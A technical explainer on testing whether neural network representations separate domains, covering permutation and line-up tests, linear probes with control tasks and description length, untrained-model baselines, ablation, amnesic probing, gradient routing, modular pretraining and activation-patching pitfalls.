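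Suppose the domain has no influence, but each dataset forms a tight cluster because of its format. Every token's neighbours then come from its own dataset and so share its domain label. kNN purity is 1.00, while shuffling the 6,000 token labels gives about 0.33 every time. With 999 shuffles, the p-value is 0.001. The researcher would get the same result after wrongly pairing datasets under one domain label, such as court opinions with patient leaflets.

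A better score excludes neighbours from the same dataset. For each token, the researcher finds the nearest tokens from the other five datasets and calculates the share that have the same domain. Averaged over all possible pairings of the datasets, this share is exactly one fifth. The researcher then checks whether the true pairing scores higher than the alternatives.

The six datasets can be paired in only 15 ways. The court opinions can go with any of five datasets, the next unpaired dataset can go with any of three, and the last two form a pair, which gives 5 × 3 × 1. Swapping the domain names doesn't add to this count, because the score depends only on which datasets are paired. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/15, or about 0.067, which occurs when the true pairing scores highest. Plotting more tokens per dataset would make the scores more precise but would not lower this minimum.

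| Design | Possible groupings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset per domain | 1 | 1 |
| 2 domains, 2 datasets each | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 domains, 2 datasets each | 15 | 0.067 |
| 2 domains, 4 datasets each | 35 | 0.029 |
| 4 domains, 2 datasets each | 105 | 0.010 |
| 3 domains, 3 datasets each | 280 | 0.004 |

Aharoni and Goldberg's five collections fall in the top row, so they can't be tested at the level of datasets. With six datasets, a result of 1/15 is still worth reporting along with the size of the score. The design cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, so missing it is not evidence that the domains overlap.

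Software can hide this limit if it handles ties incorrectly. Among 999 random pairings, the true one will come up about 67 times. A program that counts these ties will report a p-value of roughly 0.067, but one that counts only strictly higher scores will report 0.001.

The crossed design described earlier allows many more shuffles. In the lecture slides *Data Visualization* (2015), Cook compares the mathematics scores of boys and girls by shuffling gender labels within each country, so that differences between countries can't affect the result. A researcher could likewise shuffle "law" and "medicine" among the articles of one encyclopedia and, separately, among the posts of one forum. A low p-value would support a claim about those two sources, but one about law and medicine in general would still need many sources.

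### Making a test out of looking

People can notice patterns in a plot that no score was designed to measure, and Buja and colleagues devised a way to test whether such patterns could be due to chance. In their line-up protocol, a computer makes 19 plots from data in which the pattern of interest is absent and hides the real plot at a random position among them. A viewer who has not seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the real data were another random draw, the viewer would pick the real plot one time in 20, so a correct choice gives a p-value of 0.05. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) presents the protocol along with a training exercise, the Rorschach, in which analysts look at plots of random data to learn how often they see patterns in noise.

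For a t-SNE plot coloured by domain, all 20 plots would have the same dots in the same places and differ only in colour, because t-SNE does not use the labels. A method that does use the labels, such as linear discriminant analysis, has to run again after each shuffle. Buja and colleagues used a related method on 3,571 measurements of gene activity to plot 72 leukaemia patients in three classes. Most plots with shuffled classes also showed separate groups, although the real plot showed the clearest separation.

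Cook describes a published plot of 48 wasps that separated four social roles using 40 genetic measurements. In a line-up, the real plot looked no different from plots with randomly assigned roles, because the method can separate almost any groups when there are so few wasps and so many measurements. Roy Chowdhury (2014) applied line-ups to this kind of data in *Explorations of the lineup protocol for visual inference* and calls such a published separation erroneous. A plot of a few dozen documents in a feature space with thousands of dimensions would carry the same risk.

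An analyst can take the test only once, since the real plot becomes familiar. Using several viewers can give a smaller p-value. If each viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot by luck, the p-value is the probability that at least as many viewers would pick it by luck as actually did. (The 2009 paper reverses this inequality.) If two out of three viewers pick the real plot, the p-value is 0.007.

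That calculation assumes that the viewers choose independently, which is doubtful when they all see the same 20 plots. If they all respond to the same feature, they will all pick the real plot if it happens to show that feature most strongly, which has a 1 in 20 chance. Five viewers who agree may then provide no more evidence than one. *Old Wine in a New Bottle?* (Long and Kay, 2024) mentions a later model that lets the chance of a correct choice vary, which can account for some of this dependence. For the six datasets, a line-up could show all 15 pairings, but the p-value would remain 1/15 however many viewers chose the true one.

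*Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2013) compared people viewing line-ups with conventional tests. According to the summary in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023), viewers detected the effect of a single variable about as reliably as a t-test, which tests whether an effect differs from zero. Viewers did much better than the conventional test when contaminated data violated its assumptions.

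But individual viewers differ. Long and Kay reanalysed 5,664 judgments by 59 people, who looked at sets of four plots and could answer that there was no difference. One participant found 75% of the real differences but also reported a difference in 31% of the sets that had none. Two others were about equally good at telling most of the plots apart, but one was far more willing to report a difference. This willingness matters less in a standard line-up, because everyone has to choose a plot. A viewer who is bad at spotting patterns will miss real ones but will not be fooled more than one time in 20. These experiments used regression plots and colour maps, so it is uncertain how well people would judge t-SNE plots of domains.

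### After a passed test

A low p-value shows that the separation is reliable, not that it is large. In Cook's example of nearly half a million flights at Seattle–Tacoma airport, the difference in the airport's efficiency between the best and worst wind directions had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, but 31 of the 34 other wind directions also showed significant differences. With enough documents, a shift in activations too small to matter would also pass a permutation test. Researchers should therefore report the score and its chance level alongside the p-value.

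A pass also doesn't identify the cause of the separation. If the datasets within each domain share a confound, the true pairing can score highest for a reason unrelated to meaning. Because these calculations use only activations and labels, they would give the same results even if every later layer ignored the activations.

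## What does a probe establish?

Silhouette scores and kNN purity depend on distances, so a few directions with large variance can dominate them. A probe learns which directions to use. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation vector *h* by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{law} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

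Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to study image networks.

A linear probe can find a distinction that a plot misses. Suppose law and medicine differ along a single direction, with averages 2 units apart and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each domain. If the values follow bell curves, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies 97.7% of documents correctly. If 20 other directions each have a standard deviation of 10, the domain direction accounts for only 0.06% of the variance, and a PCA plot would show the two domains mixed together. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network was missing from the main components because it, too, accounted for little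 of the variance.

### From texts to a test score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model distinguishes law from medicine, and has encyclopedia articles, exam questions and forum posts on both subjects. The researcher runs each text through the model, averages the layer's activations over the text's tokens, and stores the average with the text's label, "law" or "medicine".

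The researcher next sets some texts aside for testing. A random split would put posts from the same forum in both the training set and the test set. If legal posts on that forum usually begin with the name of a US state, the probe could learn this habit and use it to score higher on the test. It is better to train on the articles and exam questions, test on the forum posts, and then repeat with each of the other sources held out. The researcher should choose the layer and the probe's settings using only the training sources.

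De Jong and colleagues split their tissue images without holding out a medical centre. The models whose features best predicted cancer type also tended to predict the centre best, so the researchers doubt that the accuracies for cancer type would be as high at a new centre.

The score then needs baselines. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) held out one type of scenario at a time. It compared its probes with a classifier that used only word frequencies, with probes trained on shuffled labels, and with probes on activations randomly compressed to 64 numbers. The paper cautions that these controls still don't rule out every cue from wording or context.

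### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score may reflect what the probe learned during its own training more than what the network had learned. With 2,000 documents in 7,168 dimensions, even a linear probe can almost always memorise random labels, though a test on new documents would reveal this. But if the inputs are tokens, the same words occur in the training and test sets, so a probe that has memorised a label for each word will also do well on the test.

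In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can do by memorising. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

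| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorising random ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on the random one.

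Selectivity can also change how two networks compare. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer predicted parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy, barely above the 96.3% for an untrained network built on ELMo's word vectors. But the probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

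A control should test for the shortcut that the probe may be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different positions in a model's written-out reasoning. The property of interest is more common at early positions, so a probe could predict it partly from position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. A researcher who suspects that a domain probe relies on source could use the same controls, replacing positions with sources.

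Some researchers dispute what selectivity measures. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see memorisation as a legitimate part of knowing a language. This objection has some force for domains too, since knowing that "plaintiff" is a legal word is part of knowing what law is about. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone, because the representation may itself make those labels easy to recover.

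### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the labels are to learn as well as how accurate the probe becomes. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident, correct probe makes the message short.

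Bob also needs the probe. In the version called online coding, Alice sends the first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For *n* labels of *K* kinds, with blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1})$$

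where $p_i$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 documents from two domains, and each of the first 100 labels takes one bit to encode. If the probe trained on those 100 gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on all the rest, the total is 237 bits. If it gives only 0.6 for the next 400 documents and reaches 0.9 for the last 500, the total is 471 bits. Both probes end up predicting equally well, but the second needs far more examples to get there.

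Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe. On ELMo's first layer, its accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, while the online codes were 96 and 515 kilobits long, respectively. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still much longer. A second method, which counts the bits Alice needs to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. Description length also varied less than accuracy when the researchers changed the probe's size or random seed.

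A short code doesn't show that the labels reflect meaning. A probe could learn from a handful of examples to rely on case citations, and the code would be very short.

### What processing cannot add

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies to every probe. Let *S* be a text, *R* its representation in the network, and *T* its label. The information that *R* carries about *T* is the uncertainty about the label before seeing *R*, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

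$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R), \qquad I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

With two equally common domains, *H*(*T*) is 1 bit. If a probe's average loss on new documents is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the domain. A probe with a loss of 0.05 bits raises this minimum to 0.95 bits. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple.

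The right-hand inequality is the data-processing inequality. The network computes *R* from the text *S*, so *R* cannot contain more information about the label than *S* does. If different texts always have different representations, *R* contains exactly as much, because one can in principle recover *S* from it.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that representations are unique in this way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it under mild conditions for decoder-only transformers, which include most large language models. With probability 1, two different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared 100,000 prompts with one another and found no two with the same representation, and they reconstructed 100 prompts exactly from the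 activations at every token in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

The state of such a model therefore contains all the text's information about domain, even if the model is untrained, and no probe is needed to establish this. The theorem doesn't extend to the output of a single expert, which may discard much of this information.

According to Pimentel and colleagues, the remaining question is how easily the information can be extracted. This matters for a router because its scores are weighted sums of the numbers in *h*, like a linear probe's. If a linear probe can read the domain from *h*, a router with suitable weights could select experts by domain. If the information is present only in a form that a linear probe can't read, the router can't use it without further processing.

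### Why an untrained network does so well

Even easy extraction may require no training. In the earlier example of an untrained network that averages random word vectors, let $e_w$ be the vector for word *w* and $f_w$ the word's share of a document. A linear probe with weights *v* then computes

$$v \cdot \sum_w f_w e_w = \sum_w f_w \, (v \cdot e_w)$$

This is a weighted sum of word frequencies, which is also what a linear bag-of-words classifier computes. The word vectors usually have fewer dimensions than there are words, so the probe can't set every word's weight freely, but it can often get close enough to the classifier's weights. The random layers of an untrained transformer add noise to the running sum without removing the word vectors from it.

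*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. In one experiment, linear probes used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words.

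The same problem occurs outside language. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probes a network that designs molecules. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, although only the trained network could design good molecules. The probes evidently did not detect what the network had learned in training. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes for comparisons between numbers scored 0.86 to 0.89 before training, probably because the probes learned a value for each number from its token.

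*Inside the Loop* (2026) studies a harder task, in which a model must follow a chain of several steps. Probes on an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance, so the success of probes on the trained model is good evidence that it learned something. Law and medicine are probably easier for a probe to tell apart, even in an untrained model, because their vocabularies differ so much.

Sometimes a researcher needs to account for two baselines at once. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) uses probes to predict which of an AI agent's actions depend on earlier ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe given only the positions of the actions scored 0.792, and one on a network with random weights scored 0.755. After controlling for position, the trained network's advantage over the random one was 0.131, a much smaller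 effect than one would infer from a comparison with chance.

### Do probes work on new datasets?

Recent results are mixed, and some failures are severe. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the training datasets, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests. On the familiar datasets, a simple classifier based on short sequences of words did nearly as well, with most accuracies above 95%.

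Slightly misplaced thresholds probably don't fully explain the probes' low scores on unfamiliar collections, although they could bring a score close to zero because each collection contained requests of only one kind. One Gemma probe flagged about 10% of an unfamiliar set of harmless requests and none of the harmful requests in one collection. Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, and the probes still classified most of them as harmful. When they paraphrased these innocent requests, the probes classified most of them as harmless.

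Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, probed seven models to predict how well language learners write, using essays from nine collections in seven languages. The probes' agreement with human ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.587 with a random split and 0.379 with a whole collection held out. A baseline that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

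The researchers think the probes had learned features of each collection, such as its topics and language. But five of the nine collections were the only ones in their language, and the collections used different rating methods, so a probe could fail such a test even if the model represented proficiency well within each language.

Other probes do transfer. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained on one kind of grammatical error often worked on other kinds and in other datasets, although they were more accurate on the kind they were trained on. Probes for true statements have done worse. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes failed when the statements were changed in simple ways, such as by negation.

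Subject matter, which is not one of these properties, may transfer more easily because words such as "plaintiff" and "placebo" mark their domains in many sources. A domain probe could therefore pass a test on a new source by using vocabulary alone.

### Four accuracies

The table below shows five imaginary studies of law and medicine, in which guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first three accuracies are for new documents from the training sources. The last is for the probe on the trained model, tested on a source not used to train the probe.

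| Trained model | Untrained model | Bag of words | Held-out source | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 96% | 97% | 60% | The sources differ in their words, with no sign of a learned domain distinction |
| 97% | 96% | 97% | 94% | The distinction transfers, but vocabulary may explain it |
| 97% | 71% | 74% | 62% | Training made something decodable, but it is tied to the sources |
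| 97% | 71% | 74% | 93% | Training made a transferable distinction easy to decode |
| 55% | 54% | 96% | 52% | The text reveals the domain, but this probe cannot extract it from the activations |

If the bag of words matches the trained model, and the trained model's accuracy on the held-out source is still 94%, the researcher should test the bag of words on that source too. A score of 93% would mean that vocabulary is enough, while 65% would suggest that the model has learned something more general than a list of words, such as which words have similar meanings. The researcher should also run this test on the untrained model before attributing the result to training.

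A probe could reach 97% accuracy on familiar sources and 62% on a new one, while baselines score poorly, if the model recognises the layout of a court opinion. A bag of words would miss that layout because it ignores word order, and recognising the layout wouldn't help with forum posts.

The table's best evidence for semantic separation is the 93% on the held-out source together with the weak baselines. But the legal sources may share a confound, and only one source was held out. When studying an expert, the researcher should also run the same probe on the vector that enters the layer, because the domain may be just as easy to decode there.

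### What probes leave open

A probe can score only 55% even when the model encodes the distinction. Suppose two coordinates of the activation are each either +1 or −1, and a document is about law when they have the same sign and about medicine when they differ. If the four combinations are equally common, no linear probe can classify more than three of them correctly, and one trained in the usual way will do no better than guessing. A small network with one hidden layer could classify all four correctly. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan found that linear probes lost accuracy in the later layers of one model, and they suspect that the representation of proficiency had become nonlinear there. Too little training data or an unsuitable layer can also make a probe fail.

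A successful probe doesn't establish that the network uses the property it detects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can detect properties that a network encodes but doesn't use, for example because those properties came with the word vectors.

The law and medicine classifier, whose output layer has the weights $w_{\text{law}}$ and $w_{\text{med}}$, shows how this can happen. If a probe finds that the subject is decodable along a direction *u*, moving *h* by an amount *c* along *u* changes the difference between the classifier's two scores by

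$$c \, (w_{\text{law}} - w_{\text{med}}) \cdot u$$

If *u* is perpendicular to $w_{\text{law}} - w_{\text{med}}$, the change is zero. The probe could then be right about every document while the classifier relied only on case citations, as in the earlier example. If *u* is a direction in an earlier layer, later layers may use it, ignore it or cancel it out, and the probe's accuracy would be the same in all three cases.

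## What does an intervention establish?

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see whether its answers change.

### Removing, swapping and adding activations

Ablation tests whether the model needs a sub-model. The researcher replaces the sub-model's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, and the result can depend on which value they choose. Suppose expert A's output along some direction is about 10 for medical papers and 12 for court opinions. Zero ablation sets this to 0, which later layers never normally receive. Accuracy may then fall because those layers rely on the constant part of the output, even if they don't use the difference of 2. Mean ablation sets the output to 11, which erases the difference and keeps the constant part. Resample ablation inserts expert A's output on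 a random other document. That value is realistic, but it may not fit the rest of the model's activations, and half the time it comes from the same domain and changes little.

Deleting an expert from a mixture-of-experts model also changes the rest of the computation, because the router selects another expert in its place. In the earlier example with four experts, the router gave experts 1 and 2 weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Without expert 1, it would select experts 2 and 3, with weights of 0.71 and 0.29. Any drop in accuracy would reflect both the loss of expert 1 and the changed contributions of experts 2 and 3.

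Three other interventions act on a single direction *u* of length 1:

$$\text{erase: } h - (u \cdot h)\,u \qquad \text{patch: } h_B + (u \cdot h_A - u \cdot h_B)\,u \qquad \text{steer: } h + c\,u$$

Erasing tests whether the model needs what the activation contains along *u*. Patching replaces the value along *u* for input *B* with the value from input *A*. Researchers also patch whole components. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of storing one component's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Steering adds a fixed amount *c* along *u* and tests whether that is enough to produce some behaviour.

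A researcher can also train one part on legal text while the rest of the model stays fixed. If the model improves, that part can learn law. Many parts of a large network probably could, so the improvement is weak evidence that this part dealt with law before the training.

### Double dissociation

Suppose a researcher removes three parts of a model, one at a time, and records how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses on tests of mathematics and law.

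| Part removed | Loss on mathematics | Loss on law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 28 |

A researcher who tested only mathematics could not distinguish A from C, even though removing C causes general damage. Testing law as well shows that removing A hurts mathematics more than law, but this difference could come from the tests themselves. One wrong step can ruin a calculation, so almost any damage to the model might hurt mathematics more. That explanation is unlikely because removing B hurts law more than mathematics. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

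Comparing drops in percentage points can mislead when the tests differ in difficulty. If both tests offer four options per question, guessing scores 25% on average. If the intact model scores 85% on mathematics and 60% on law, removing C then eliminates half of its advantage over guessing in mathematics (30 of 60 points) but four fifths of it in law (28 of 35).

The researcher also needs to remove random parts of the same size as A. If these removals typically lower scores by 27 points on mathematics and 2 on law, A is no more specialized for mathematics than a random part. The random parts should also match A in how much the model uses them. Deleting experts that the router rarely selects would lower scores by almost nothing in any domain, so even a frequently used general-purpose expert would look important by comparison.

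Jin and colleagues added removable experts for hazardous biology to models, and in one model they tested whether removing the same number of other experts would have the same effect. Removing the eight added experts from every layer lowered accuracy on the hazardous-biology test from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing eight random original experts from every layer left it at 78.9%, averaged over five random choices. Accuracy on a general test was about 82% in both cases.

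This control did not match experts by how much the model used them. In the biology models, the added experts received 65–76% of the routing weight on hazardous-biology text, while eight random experts out of 256 would receive about 1%. But the added experts also received 20% of the weight on general text in this model, and removing them lowered general accuracy by only 0.9 points. So removing heavily used experts doesn't always lower accuracy much, although training had prepared the original experts to handle general text alone.

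### Erasing what a probe can find

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a language model uses the properties that probes detect. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's last layer, then erased the directions the probe relied on. They trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the altered activations. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

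BERT's word accuracy was 94% before any erasure. Its activations have 768 dimensions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
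| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, yet erasing this information did not reduce the model's word accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with word accuracy after erasure (rank correlation about 0.09). Elazar and colleagues conclude that how well a probe decodes a property does not indicate how important the property is to the model.

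Six properties are too few to measure a correlation well, and the number of erased directions varied enormously. For grammatical relations, random erasure did nearly as much damage as targeted erasure. Subtracting the damage from random erasure raises the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage to about 0.6, which could still easily be due to chance. The results for phrase boundaries are firmer evidence, because they show directly that a probe can succeed on information the model's next step does not need.

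Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had erased more than they intended. They gave BERT the correct value of the erased property as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Its accuracy at predicting words recovered to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had probably removed other information too.

The result also depended on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict, as it could in the experiments above. With that word hidden, as in BERT's original training, erasing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The model may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this experiment did not alter. The method erases only what linear probes can find, so it would miss a property that depends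 on whether two coordinates have the same sign.

### Training a model so that a part can be removed

Instead of searching a finished network for the place where it encodes a domain, researchers can choose a place in advance and train the network accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of a network each training example can change. Training normally adjusts every parameter according to its gradient, which indicates how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments by replacing an activation *a* with

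$$m\,a + (1 - m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

Here stop(*a*) has the same value as *a*, but the training algorithm treats it as a constant. The expression therefore always equals *a*, so the network's output is unchanged. When *m* = 1, training on the example adjusts parameters through this activation as usual, and when *m* = 0 it makes no adjustments through this activation.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed training so that images of 0–4 adjusted only the first 16 numbers and images of 5–9 only the last 16, and they added a penalty that discouraged large values. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct all the digits from the last 16 numbers. It succeeded with 5–9 but produced almost the same image for every 0–4. Without routing, even a network trained on only half the digits produced encodings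 from which the other half could be reconstructed well.

The method also worked on a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", Cloud and colleagues let the training example adjust only one coordinate of the running sum in layers 6 to 18. After training, they could steer the model towards writing about California by adding a number to that coordinate. The tokens most closely aligned with it included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once a part of the network has features for the labelled examples, it also handles similar unlabelled ones, so other parts are under less training pressure to learn the same features.

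Their virology test shows why measuring a single domain is not enough. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the model's loss by 1.69 on hazardous-biology texts but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the damage was general. They repaired much of it by fine-tuning on web text for 32 steps, then retrained the model on two of the biology texts. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation lowered the biology figure only to 0.17, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

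Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing a dissociation across several domains in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a small module for each domain to every layer, and switch off the modules for domains that a user should not have access to. They compare the resulting model with separate models trained without the unwanted data. Their score is the fraction of ordinary training that would produce the same loss, so a score of 1 means the model does as well as an ordinary one.

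On children's stories with four removable topics, the topics left switched on scored 0.95 on average. With only the module for stories about aliens switched on, stories about deadlines scored 0.61. A model not trained on the deadline stories scored 0.65, so most of the 0.61 probably came from general language ability.

Roland and colleagues also trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It closely matched separately trained models in what it kept and lost, and the researchers could switch on several modules together without loss. When they labelled only half the training data, the removed domains scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 for models trained on filtered data. Filtering fails here because the model still learns from the unlabelled documents, whereas absorption directs much of that learning into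 the removable modules.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a bilingual model from which they wanted to remove Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's knowledge of Spanish was equivalent to what an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or less than 1% of the unlabelled text.

Jin and colleagues put the removed experts back into their version of the Qwen3.5 model, which raised its accuracy on the hazardous-biology test from 32.4% to 80.8% while every other parameter stayed the same. The knowledge needed for these answers therefore depends heavily on those experts. But in all these studies, training created the separation, so they don't show that ordinary models keep domains in separate parts.

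### How fast the knowledge returns

Removal can hide knowledge without destroying it. Fine-tuning can test for this, because a model usually recovers hidden knowledge faster than it learns from scratch.

Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer for biology, deleted them after training, and then fine-tuned the model on a mixture that was half biology. The model took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology, to reach the loss of an ordinary model. A model trained without biology or related subjects also took 350 steps, and one trained without biology alone took 325. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted topics, took only 50. Deleting the reserved parameters therefore slowed relearning about as much as leaving biology out of training. Reserving them slowed general learning by about 5%.

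The results are less clear for models that have already learned the knowledge. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, excluding life-science material. The original model scored 83.2% on hazardous biology, where guessing would give 25%. RMU had lowered this to 44.1%, but fine-tuning brought it back to 78.3%. With the new method, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 32.4% to 42.8%.

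That last figure applies when the developer fine-tunes the model before deleting the removable experts. Someone who downloads the public version can only fine-tune what is left. When Jin and colleagues did this, accuracy rose to 63.0%, close to the 62.9% they measured after deleting the experts but before using RMU to clean up the remaining parameters. In a second model, Intern-S2, the corresponding figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the clean-up in these two models but not the effect of the deletion. In a third, Gemma 4, accuracy was 55.7% after fine-tuning, compared with 70.2% before the clean-up, so part of the clean-up survived.

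### Backups and unusual activations

Removing a part can have no effect even if the model normally uses it. Suppose either of two experts is enough to answer legal questions. Removing either one alone would not change the model's score, but removing both might lower it by 30 points. Later components of a language model can also compensate when researchers ablate an earlier one, even though they are otherwise inactive on the task, as McGrath and others found in work cited by Makelov and colleagues. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that the part does nothing for the domain. Removing parts in combination helps, but a layer with 384 experts has 73,536 pairs alone.

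An intervention can also mislead by producing an activation that no real input would produce, because the model's response may then reveal little about its normal operation. Zero ablation is an obvious example. Patching can have the same problem, even though the inserted values come from real inputs. A patch along a single direction combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and that combination may never occur normally.

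### The dispute over patched subspaces

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals the input. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0.

Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Without the patch, the first number varies with the input but does not affect the output, while the second affects the output but never varies. The patch transfers the first number's variation to the second. This creates a route that the network does not use, and makes it look as though the direction normally carries the input to the output.

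They found the same pattern in GPT-2. The model has to continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and to do so it uses information about which name came first. The researchers searched for a direction with distributed alignment search, an algorithm that adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as desired. In one part of layer 8, patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but patching all the activations in that part slightly strengthened the preference. When the researchers removed the portion of the direction that does not affect the output of the next set of weights, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the running sum after layer 8 still had a large effect after the same check.

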